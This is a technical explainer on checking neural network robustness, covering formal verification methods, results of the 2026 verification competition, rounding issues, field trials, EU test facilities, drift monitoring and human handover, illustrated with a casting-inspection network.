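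### Three steps

In Part 2 of the 24029 series, ISO/IEC divide the work into three steps:

1. Model the system with a mathematical description that captures everything it can do.
2. State the requirement as a mathematical formula.
3. Run a method that checks the model against the requirement. It returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

A network on its own is easy to model, because a trained network is already a formula. Modelling is much harder if the requirement also concerns a camera or a robot arm, since somebody has to describe those in formulas too. A counterexample is a specific input that breaks the requirement, and anyone can check it by running the network. If the method returns no answer, the network may or may not meet the requirement.

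### A small network by hand

Suppose a tiny network receives two sensor readings from a casting, x1 and x2, which can be negative, and computes

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

ReLU, a very common non-linear function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network labels the casting "sound" if y is above 0. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the label is "sound". The label must stay the same when each reading changes by up to a certain amount.

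Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range. If each reading may move by 0.1, x1 + x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and x1 − x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. All these values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Therefore y is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. These few arithmetic steps prove that y stays above 0 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

If each reading can change by up to 0.3, x1 + x2 lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and x1 − x2 lies between −0.1 and 1.1. ReLU turns the second range into 0 to 1.1, so interval arithmetic puts y between −0.2 and 2.1. This range includes values below 0, so the result is inconclusive. The range is too wide because the smallest sum requires x1 to be 0.7, while the largest difference requires it to be 1.3, and no input satisfies both.

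Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If x1 is at least as large as x2, ReLU changes nothing, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2, which is at least 0.4. If x1 is smaller than x2, the second ReLU returns 0, so y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.9. In both cases y is at least 0.4, so the label is "sound" for every permitted input.

If each reading may move by up to 0.6, then x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.1 is a permitted input. It gives y = 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the label changes. The requirement is therefore false, and no method could prove it. The label stays the same for any movement smaller than 0.5, but interval arithmetic alone can prove this only for movements smaller than 0.25.

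### Sound and complete methods

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a method *sound* if every requirement it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true requirement as true. Interval arithmetic is sound, but it is not complete because it cannot prove the requirement for a movement of 0.3, which is true. A random search that reports "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete but not sound.

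Soundness matters more than completeness for safety. An incomplete method may leave an engineer without an answer, but an unsound one can produce a false proof, and the engineer may then deploy a dangerous network.

### The techniques and their costs

Solvers treat the problem as a set of equations and inequalities. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver receives the network's formulas, the permitted inputs and the opposite of the requirement, here that y is 0 or less. It then searches for numbers that satisfy all of these. Any such numbers are a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exist, the requirement is true. A mixed-integer programming solver looks for the smallest possible y. It needs a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. In the example with a movement of 0.3, only x1 − x2 can change sign, so one variable is enough,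 and the solver finds that the minimum y is 0.4.

Solvers can be both sound and complete, but they may be very slow. Each undecided ReLU doubles the number of possible cases, so 30 of them give more than a billion. A good solver rules out many cases at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Solvers also calculate with rounded numbers. Szász and colleagues cite 2021 work by Dániel Zombori and others, who built a network for which this rounding leads to false proofs.

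*Abstract interpretation* replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that contains it. The ranges of interval arithmetic are the simplest such shape. A *zonotope* also records which values depend on the same inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) explains zonotopes with a network almost identical to the one above. A zonotope keeps additions and subtractions exact, and adds one new unknown for the error at each undecided ReLU. With a movement of 0.3, it puts y between 0.35 and about 1.64, which is close to the true range of 0.4 to 1.6 and gives a proof without any splitting.

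*Bound propagation* encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines and expresses the result in terms of the inputs. In the example, x1 − x2 lies between −0.1 and 1.1, and over this range its ReLU never exceeds 11/12 × (x1 − x2 + 0.1). Putting this into the formula for y gives

y ≥ 1/12 × x1 + 23/12 × x2 − 11/120.

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, where it equals 0.35, the same lower bound the zonotope gave. The calculation is quick and runs well on graphics processors. But in a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true values add up from layer to layer, and the final bound may be too loose to prove robustness.

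The best current tools therefore combine bound propagation with *branch and bound*. They first try a bound that is quick to compute. If that fails, they split the problem, as in the two cases above, and try again on each part. With enough time, this is a complete method. A tool can split the input ranges when there are only a few inputs, but photographs have too many pixels for this, so it usually has to split the undecided ReLUs instead.

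*Reachability analysis* suits networks that act repeatedly, such as one that steers a robot arm. It starts from a set of possible positions and encloses every action the network might take from them. It then uses a model of the surroundings to enclose all the next positions, and repeats this for each step. Errors build up as it does so. If each step makes the enclosure 5 per cent wider than it should be, it is about eleven times too wide after 50 steps, and the analysis may fail to rule out a collision that could never happen.

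The choice of technique also depends on the type of network. ISO/IEC note that engineers can translate a binarised network, whose internal values are all binary, exactly into a Boolean formula and give this to a solver. For a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one input to the next, they can train a simpler machine with a finite number of states to imitate it, then examine that machine using *model checking*. The result applies to the real network only as far as the imitation is accurate.

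### From collision avoidance to aircraft parts

Formal methods had an early success with ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to choose its advice. Each takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, an SMT solver they had adapted to ReLU. One property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Such a property covers a whole region of possible encounters instead of only those close to one example.

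Each network has 300 ReLUs, so going through the cases one by one would have been hopeless. Reluplex split a ReLU into cases only when it had to, but some checks still took days and others never finished. An annual contest now uses the ten properties as a standard exercise (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It checks four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases. Three tools solved every case within the limit of 116 seconds, often in a few seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, about a quarter. An engineer still has to judge whether each violation would matter in flight.

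Aerospace companies have since taken an interest. Collins Aerospace gave the competition three predictive maintenance networks, which estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of its requirements limit how far the prediction may move when up to 16 of the 400 or more inputs change by as much as 40 per cent. Others require the prediction to move in the right direction when the inputs shift. Seven tools solved all 62 cases, finding counterexamples in 17.

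Collins and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a joint report in 2023 on using formal methods to gain assurance about machine learning. This work helps prepare for certifying neural networks but is still far from certifying one. Athavale and colleagues tested their tool on types of network already in use, including one that sorts particles at the physics laboratory CERN and one that recognises a person's activity from wearable sensors.

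### The 2026 verification competition

Eleven teams took part in VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, in July 2026, and its main track had 24 sets of problems. The previous contest had 8 teams and 16 main sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (94 per cent), giving proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182.

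Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. It solved 3,108 cases, and none of its answers counted as wrong. The French tool PyRAT came third with 2,679. A deliberately simple program, which searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, solved 1,551. Someone without special expertise could therefore expect to settle nearly half of these problems.

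The winner's results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Parameters per network | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Small photographs in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
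| Image networks with costly proofs | not given | 60 | 38 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36 |

Difficulty depends on more than the size of the network. Some requirements for the network with 138 million parameters allow only a single pixel to change. For the traffic signs, all 36 results were counterexamples, so no tool proved any case.

A factory cannot infer from a success rate of 94 per cent how likely it is to get a proof for its own network. The participants voted on which problems to include, and the α,β-CROWN team had proposed 7 of the 24 sets, some jointly with others. Several proposers had removed easy cases. Teams could tune their tools to the problems, and most factories could not tune them as effectively.

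Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. An early version of a tool called Agate had the most, 955, which its developer blames on a late programming error that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. The totals combine false proofs and faulty counterexamples, although a false proof is far more dangerous to a user.

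They also leave out false proofs that nobody exposed. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the counterexample through the network, and if it works, the proof was false. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns full points. On the image transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the proposers had removed the transformer cases for which they could find counterexamples, so its perfect score may be weak evidence that its proofs are correct. To catch such errors, some problem sets contain hidden counterexamples or have answers known in advance. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a buyer could ask a supplier to confirm an important proof with a second tool.

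Provable robustness is still much lower than robustness measured with attacks. The top network on RobustBench classifies 73.71 per cent of small pictures correctly under attack. The competition included a network trained specifically to make proofs possible for changes of the same size. It classifies 57.19 per cent of normal pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and stable for only 35.49 per cent. Some of the gap exists because attacks miss weaknesses, but much of it must come from the accuracy lost in such training.

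### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network, so it also works for large ones. The system makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, runs them all through the network, and reports the most frequent label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that this label cannot change as long as the photograph moves by less than a radius R:

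R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise (its standard deviation), p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With only two labels, p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar photographs largely overlap, so a small change to the photograph can shift the share of each label only slightly.

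Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies "defective". With 99.9 per cent confidence, the true share is at least 98.6 per cent. Φ⁻¹(0.986) is about 2.2, so R is about 0.55. R measures change over the whole picture, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. One pixel alone could change by 0.55, but if all 10,000 pixels in the picture change equally, each can change by only 0.0055, or about 1.4 brightness levels out of 255.

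The probability here has a different meaning from the failure rates in the previous section. A failure rate allows for rare harmful perturbations, whereas smoothing rules out any harmful perturbation within the radius, even one chosen by an attacker. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the risk that this conclusion is wrong because the 10,000 copies were an unlucky sample.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, so a factory that tests with smoothing and then runs the plain network has no guarantee. Running the network thousands of times per casting may also be too slow for a production line. The noise can hide small cracks, and increasing it allows a larger radius but hides more of them.

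### One photograph at a time

Since most proofs about images are local, a supplier has to repeat the proof for many photographs and count the successes. Each proof is certain, but the share of successes still has a sampling error. If the proof succeeds for 960 of 1,000 randomly chosen castings, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share among all castings runs from about 94.8 to 97.2 per cent.

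Global proofs avoid this, but they are harder because they compare every pair of similar inputs. Earlier tools could handle about 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues reached 500 in a wide network, and six layers of 50 ReLUs each in a deep one. That is still tiny for an image network, though it may be enough for one that reads a few sensors.

Athavale and colleagues also had to weaken the requirement, because a useful network has to change its label somewhere. In their version, two similar inputs must receive the same label only if the network is confident about both. The label can then change where confidence is low, and the factory can send low-confidence castings to a human inspector. A network that is never confident would also meet this requirement, so the supplier should state how many castings go to the inspector.

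### Real lighting is not pixel noise

Many proofs cover small, independent changes to each pixel. Dimming the lamp changes all the pixels together, and by much more. If a uniformly grey picture with pixel values of 0.5 becomes half as bright, the new picture is a distance of 25 from the original, about 45 times the radius in the smoothing example.

It often helps if the formula describes how the inputs really change. Suppose a weaker lamp multiplies both readings in the small network by the same factor s. Then y = ReLU(1.5s) − ReLU(0.5s) = s, which is above 0 for any positive s, so the label holds however far the lamp dims. Halving the light moves x1 by 0.5, but a proof that lets both readings move independently by 0.5 fails, because it must also cover x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, a combination that gives y = 0 and that the lamp can never produce.

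Some of the competition's problems take this approach. In one set, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the tools analyse both networks together. Six tools solved all 72 cases. The proofs cover every picture that the second network can generate within the stated range, so their practical value depends on how realistic those pictures are. Another set concerns camera movement in indoor scenes, and the winner solved 99 of 100 cases. However, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than it could move on a loose bracket in a factory.

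Nobody has a convincing formula for how a worn mould or a film of oil changes the appearance of a casting, so for these changes, photographs of real castings remain better evidence than a proof based on an invented formula.

### Computer arithmetic

Proofs usually apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers returns 0, because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. Rounding also means that the order of additions can change the result, and on a graphics processor that order may vary between runs.

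Szász and colleagues hid sums of this kind in a network that recognises handwritten digits and used them as switches. Turning the switch on cut the network's accuracy from 98.11 per cent to 0.11 per cent. In one version, the switch was on when a graphics processor handled pictures one at a time and off when it handled them in batches of ten. The researchers tested eight verification methods, including one that α,β-CROWN builds on. None reliably detected the switch that depended on whether the arithmetic was 32-bit or 64-bit.

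An attacker has to build such a network on purpose. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually small, and a supplier can allow for them by proving that y is above 0.001 instead of above 0. This margin does not help against a hidden switch, so a buyer who does not trust the source of a network needs other protection too.

Szász and colleagues think a proof can cover the real system only with strong assumptions about the computer. If the computer always adds numbers in the same known order, a verification tool can follow that order and allow for each rounding. *TAO* (2025) points out that making computers this predictable slows them down and takes engineering work. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines tools that check the network's program code, but these do not scale well to large networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under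 Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for proofs based on a limit on how fast the output can change.

Rounding even complicates the judging of the competition, because a counterexample very close to the border may work on one computer and fail on another. Since 2026 the organisers have accepted counterexamples with an output error of up to 0.0001, but they do not use these borderline cases to declare another tool's proof false.

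When a supplier moves a network to a different chip, the arithmetic or the order of calculations may change. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC recommend using statistical methods to check whether these changes break the thresholds. The supplier should also repeat the proof using the new chip's numerical precision.

### Large transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are especially hard to analyse. Their *self-attention* layers weigh each part of the input by its relation to the other parts. This requires multiplying quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products only loosely. ISO/IEC call these layers the most challenging part of verifying a transformer.

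The networks in the competition's set of image transformers had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and each colour value could change by only 1 out of 255. Another set, on generating images, also included transformers, and its networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100 times larger than the largest of these. Researchers are working on tighter bounds, as in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), but the gap in size remains large.

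Another option is to verify a small network that works alongside the large one. In one of the competition's problem sets, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The proposers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting numbers, and required the network to give the same answer everywhere in the box. Two tools solved all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662.

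Such a network could serve as a formally verified filter in front of a chatbot, but the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. Some counterexamples may be points in the box that don't match any real sentence. A user may also find a wording that falls outside the box.

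## Checking robustness in real use

Production lines and clinics expose a neural network to conditions that nobody thought to include in a test or a proof. Field trials, observation and expert judgement are empirical methods used to look for these conditions. Some of this work has to continue after delivery, because the network, its equipment and its inputs can change.

### Field trials, silent running and expert review

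In their overview, ISO/IEC define a field trial as a trial of a new system in the actual situations for which it is intended, possibly with a restricted group of users. Because those situations include the surroundings and how people use the system, observing the eye-screening system in Thai clinics revealed the bright rooms and slow internet connections, which a collection of good photographs could not show. A provider can begin cautiously with what AESIA call canary deployment, giving a new version to a small share of users and watching for problems.

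In *silent running*, the network processes every case, but decision-makers don't see its output and the existing process continues, so the network's errors do no harm. Jethro Kwong and colleagues described such a trial in 2022, for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 90 per cent in development to 50 per cent in the silent trial, no better than chance. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for these shifts, the model's AUROC was 85 to 91 per cent on two further sets of silent data.

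Silent running still requires someone to find out the right answers. When the network and the inspector disagree about a casting, a third person can examine it, but defects that both miss stay hidden. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose that in a month the inspector finds 80 defects and the network finds 90, and 72 of these are found by both. The network found 90 per cent of the inspector's defects, so its 90 may be about 90 per cent of all defects. That suggests a total of 100, of which both missed two. The real number missed is probably higher, because a crack that is hard for one to detect is often hard for the other.

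Silent running cannot show how people will react to the network, but in a hospital it gives more reliable figures than later monitoring does. Once doctors act on sepsis alerts, early treatment may prevent sepsis and make a correct alert look like a false one.

Expert reviewers judge whether the network's outputs are acceptable. A foundry engineer might notice that the network labels a cracked casting "defective" because of a smudge next to the crack, a flaw that can't be found by counting correct labels. But experts disagree, and the percentage of cases on which they agree can overstate their consistency. If two reviewers each accept 90 per cent of outputs, they will agree on 82 per cent of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures in the ISO/IEC overview, corrects for chance agreement. If the two actually agree on 90 per cent of cases, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about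 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

ISO/IEC say that empirical results are hard to reproduce because of this subjective element. Another reason is that conditions change between trials. A trial in June doesn't test the network at dusk in December, and the staff who took part may have been unusually keen. The factory can make a trial easier to check by logging the light level and software version and keeping the photographs. Others can then rerun the network on the saved photographs and repeat the expert review, even though they can't repeat the trial itself.

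### Public test facilities

Small firms often have no production line or hospital in which to try out a neural network. The EU and its member states have therefore spent over €220 million on four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, according to the European Commission's *Testing and experimentation facilities*. The facilities take working prototypes and nearly finished systems, which correspond to technology readiness levels 6 to 8 on a scale of 9.

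AI-MATTERS, the network for manufacturing, has 25 partners in eight countries and runs until the end of 2027, according to ITA's *AI MATTERS*. In the launch announcement, Ritzau's *European testing and experimentation facilities xTEF are open for business*, the network's coordinator put the number of services at about 290. The services include tests of visual inspection and predictive maintenance on pilot production lines. In the Czech Republic, small firms get favourable terms and large ones pay the market price, according to CIIRC.

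The published results are mostly individual cases. Futurium's *From Testing to Deployment* describes a test of software from the company CASP that plans the work of several robots. Minor reconfigurations took 5.5 hours instead of one to two months, and the robots avoided every collision. Futurium does not give the number of runs. If there were only ten, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. In FBK's *AI for manufacturing* (2026), an Italian partner reports using formal methods to check a robot-programming platform for the company Robotizr, but gives no figures.

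TEF-Health, the network for healthcare, has 52 partners in nine countries, according to Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health*. TEF-Health's *Impact*, a page of live figures, lists 346 services, 158 signed contracts and 100 organisations served, nearly all of them small or medium-sized. Products advanced by an average of 0.9 readiness levels per contract, but these levels measure how close a product is to market, not how robust it is. The budget is €60 million over five years, according to TEF-Health's July 2026 webinar slides. That is about €380,000 per contract so far, although the money also pays for equipment and future work.

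In one case presented at the same webinar, CardioAI, which analyses heart recordings, obtained a CE mark after the network helped with its documents and audit findings. This was regulatory support, not a robustness test. TEF-Health (2026) lists a case that is closer to a robustness test, a comparison of breathing-tracking models during vigorous movement and at rest. A firm that wants evidence of robustness should therefore order a specific test, with its own thresholds, instead of relying on having used a facility.

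### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a provider develops and tries out a system under a plan agreed with an authority. The AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox or take part in a joint one. The authority gives guidance and writes an exit report. Other authorities and notified bodies must take the report favourably into account, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. If the provider follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authority may not impose fines under the Act, but the provider remains liable for any damage.

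The main public result of Spain's pilot sandbox is the set of guides discussed earlier. These show other firms what an authority may expect, but they do not measure whether the systems in the sandbox became more robust. The test facilities can support sandboxes, so a provider could get measurements from a test facility and legal guidance from a sandbox.

### Changes that undo earlier evidence

*Compression* makes a network fit a smaller or cheaper chip, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits or deleting those that seem to matter least. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues found that deleting weights barely changed overall accuracy but disproportionately harmed performance on a small set of unusual images. It also made networks more sensitive to noise and blur. A supplier should therefore run the original and compressed networks on the same photographs and count the labels that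 change in each direction. AESIA wants tests to use hardware that exactly matches the final system's memory, speed and numerical precision. Speed matters because a correct answer is useless if it arrives after the casting has left the belt.

A software update can have large effects even if it does not change the network. Clarisse de Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial breast-screening system on past mammograms from a British screening programme. With its preset threshold, the system would have recalled 48 per cent of women for further tests. Adjusting the threshold to local data lowered this to 13 per cent. Upgrading the mammography machines' software then roughly tripled the recall rate, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

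A new camera takes the casting inspector outside its stated domain, which covers only one camera model. While it still has the old camera, the factory can collect paired data by photographing the same defective castings with both.

*Retraining* produces a new network, so results for the old one no longer apply. A network retrained on photographs taken under a new lamp may get worse at handling photographs taken under the old lamp. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. In the US, a change control plan can specify in advance which tests a medical device must pass after its network is retrained.

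*Changed inputs*, such as shinier steel or older patients, are the hardest to notice because nobody has changed the system, and only continued checking will reveal them.

### What the draft standard requires after delivery

In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC set out duties for each later stage of a system's life:

| Stage | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Any assessment of new hardware or software must consider changed arithmetic and reordered calculations, where applicable | Test statistically whether the change breaks the thresholds |
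| Operation | Regularly collect data that represent actual use and check them against the original thresholds | – |
| Continuous learning | Test the updated network on both the earlier and the new data distribution, and record the results | – |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original tests and the checks made in operation, and document how the network and its domain have changed | Use several data sets that represent the domain as it is now |
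| Retirement | – | Make a final assessment to help design the successor |

The draft gives no intervals or sample sizes for the tests in operation and under continuous learning. It also requires re-evaluation only if the system's life cycle includes it, so a provider who plans none doesn't have to do any. A buyer can use the contract to set the intervals and sample sizes and to require re-evaluation.

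The draft distinguishes networks that stay unchanged from those that learn continuously, but a network that the supplier retrains once a year does not fit neatly into either group. AESIA treats planned retraining as continuous learning, which is the safer reading because both can cause forgetting.

### A weekly alarm

Suppose that each week the factory draws 200 castings with known defects at random from a large store and sends them past the camera. The network normally misses six of them, or 3 per cent. An alarm sounds if it misses 11 or more.

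If each casting is an independent trial, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The chance of a false alarm in a given week is the sum, over every k from 11 to 200, of

C(200, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k castings from 200. The sum is 0.040, so the alarm sounds falsely in about 4 per cent of weeks, or twice a year.

Now suppose a failing lamp doubles the miss rate to 6 per cent, a rise of 3 percentage points, which is the limit in the casting claim. Replacing 0.03 with 0.06 and 0.97 with 0.94 gives 0.66. The alarm therefore has a 66 per cent chance of sounding in any given week, 88 per cent within two weeks and 96 per cent within three. The factory can trade false alarms against missed ones by moving the alarm level:

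| Alarm level | False alarm (miss rate 3%) | Alarm if the rate is 4.5% | Alarm if the rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 misses | 4.0% of weeks | 29% | 66% |
| 13 misses | 0.8% of weeks | 12% | 42% |

The lower alarm level seems better here, because letting defective castings through after a late alarm is worse than spending an hour checking the lamp and lens after a false one.

The calculation assumes a fresh selection each week. If the factory used the same 200 castings every time, the network would tend to miss the same six, and even eight misses would be suspicious. A fixed set is therefore more sensitive to a change in the lamp or camera, but handling may gradually scratch the castings. Neither method would reveal a new kind of defect from a worn mould, because the store contains only castings with old kinds of defect. To find new kinds, the factory has to re-inspect a sample of the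 castings that the network passes.

### When the right answers arrive late or never

Without such a store, the factory might learn of missed defects only when customers complain. It produces about 40 defective castings a week, so a 3-point rise in the miss rate means 1.2 extra misses a week. With the weekly alarm, about two extra defective castings get through on average before it sounds. If the factory has to wait six months for complaints, about 31 get through.

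Many hospitals cannot set up a store of known cases, because they cannot send the same patients through again, but they can look for changes in the data. In 2024 Ali Kore and colleagues studied chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tests on the images could detect the change when the disease appeared, but the network's measured performance stayed fairly stable. A shift in the data is therefore a reason to investigate and does not by itself show that performance has dropped. The tests' ability to detect shifts depended heavily on the number of images.

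More recent methods try to identify which shifts are harmful. Vallijah Subasri and colleagues (2025) monitored models that predict deaths in hospital, using records of about 143,000 patients from seven hospitals in Toronto. Their monitor detected harmful shifts from changes in patients, hospital type and laboratory tests without using patient outcomes. Retraining the models when the monitor detected such a shift improved their performance during the pandemic.

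*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), by Viet Nguyen and colleagues, describes a monitor that compares the network in use with alternative models that fit the training data about equally well. If these models disagree with the network much more often on new data than on familiar data, the training data no longer determine the answer, and the monitor raises an alarm. It gave few false alarms for harmless shifts in the data. Also in 2025, Angéline Pouget and colleagues proposed a "suitability filter", which is closer to a robustness claim. The user sets the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, and a statistical test uses the network's outputs to estimate whether the drop on unlabelled data exceeds it.

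Simpler estimates use the network's own confidence. AESIA recommends one called confidence-based performance estimation. Suppose the network's confidence is 99 per cent for each of 80 castings and 70 per cent for each of another 20. If these figures are accurate, it should be right on roughly 93 of the 100 (79.2 + 14). But a network can be just as confident when it is wrong, so the estimate may rise as performance falls.

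No method that sees only a network's inputs and outputs can fully capture the effect of data drift on accuracy in every case, although AESIA also repeats a claim by the software maker NannyML that its algorithm can do so. If a customer starts to reject pores that used to be acceptable, the photographs and the network's outputs stay the same, but more of those outputs are wrong. Label-free monitoring is useful because it is cheap and fast, but someone still has to determine the right answer for a small random sample of cases.

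### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A system can also check each input as it arrives and pass unfamiliar ones to a person. ISO/IEC count this as robustness achieved by organisational means, and the assessment can then focus on how well the system detects unfamiliar inputs. A simple detector flags an input when the network assigns a low probability to its top prediction. Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation.

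Detectors work much better on inputs that are clearly unlike the training data than on inputs that differ only slightly from it. In OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark by Jingyang Zhang and colleagues, a leading method for a large image network had an AUROC of about 96 per cent at telling familiar pictures from very different ones, but only about 78 per cent when the unfamiliar pictures resembled the training data. The harder case matters more in a factory, where an oily casting is much more likely to appear than an unrelated object.

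Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that common detectors measure the wrong thing, because uncertainty about a label is different from the novelty of an input. The casting network may label a crack with high confidence even when the pump model was absent from its training data, and the detector would then let the casting pass. A faint pore in a familiar model may get a low-confidence label, which would send that casting to the inspector. The detector is still useful for catching errors, but the supplier should not describe it as detecting everything outside the domain.

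Even a good detector creates work for the inspector. Suppose 200 of the factory's 100,000 castings a year are oily, and the detector flags 90 per cent of the oily ones and 5 per cent of the rest. The inspector then receives about 5,170 castings a year, of which only 180 are oily, and the detector misses the other 20 oily castings.

### Handing over to a person

People are poor at catching a system's mistakes once its output has influenced them. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists got about 80 per cent of their assessments right when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent. An inspector who receives a doubtful casting should therefore judge it before seeing the network's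 label.

People also become less reliable when what they are looking for is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A detector that sends the inspector thousands of castings without defects may likewise make the inspector more likely to miss the few defective ones.

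Handover can work well if the system has learned when a person is likely to do better. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) trained a system to choose between an AI's reading of a mammogram and the clinicians'. On past British cases, it produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual double reading while missing no more cancers, and it would have cut the clinicians' workload by two thirds. The researchers used decisions that clinicians had already made, so they did not test how clinicians would behave if given only the difficult cases.

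A person may also react too slowly when a machine is moving. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. A robot arm that no longer recognises its surroundings should therefore stop before calling someone. For less urgent cases, AESIA proposes an automatic shutdown if nobody responds to an alert within a set safe period.

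The claim for such a system has to cover the detector and the person together. If the detector flags 90 per cent of cracked, oily castings, and the inspector finds the crack in 75 per cent of the flagged castings, together they catch about 68 per cent. The factory can check this figure by putting some cracked, oily castings on the line without telling the inspector when.
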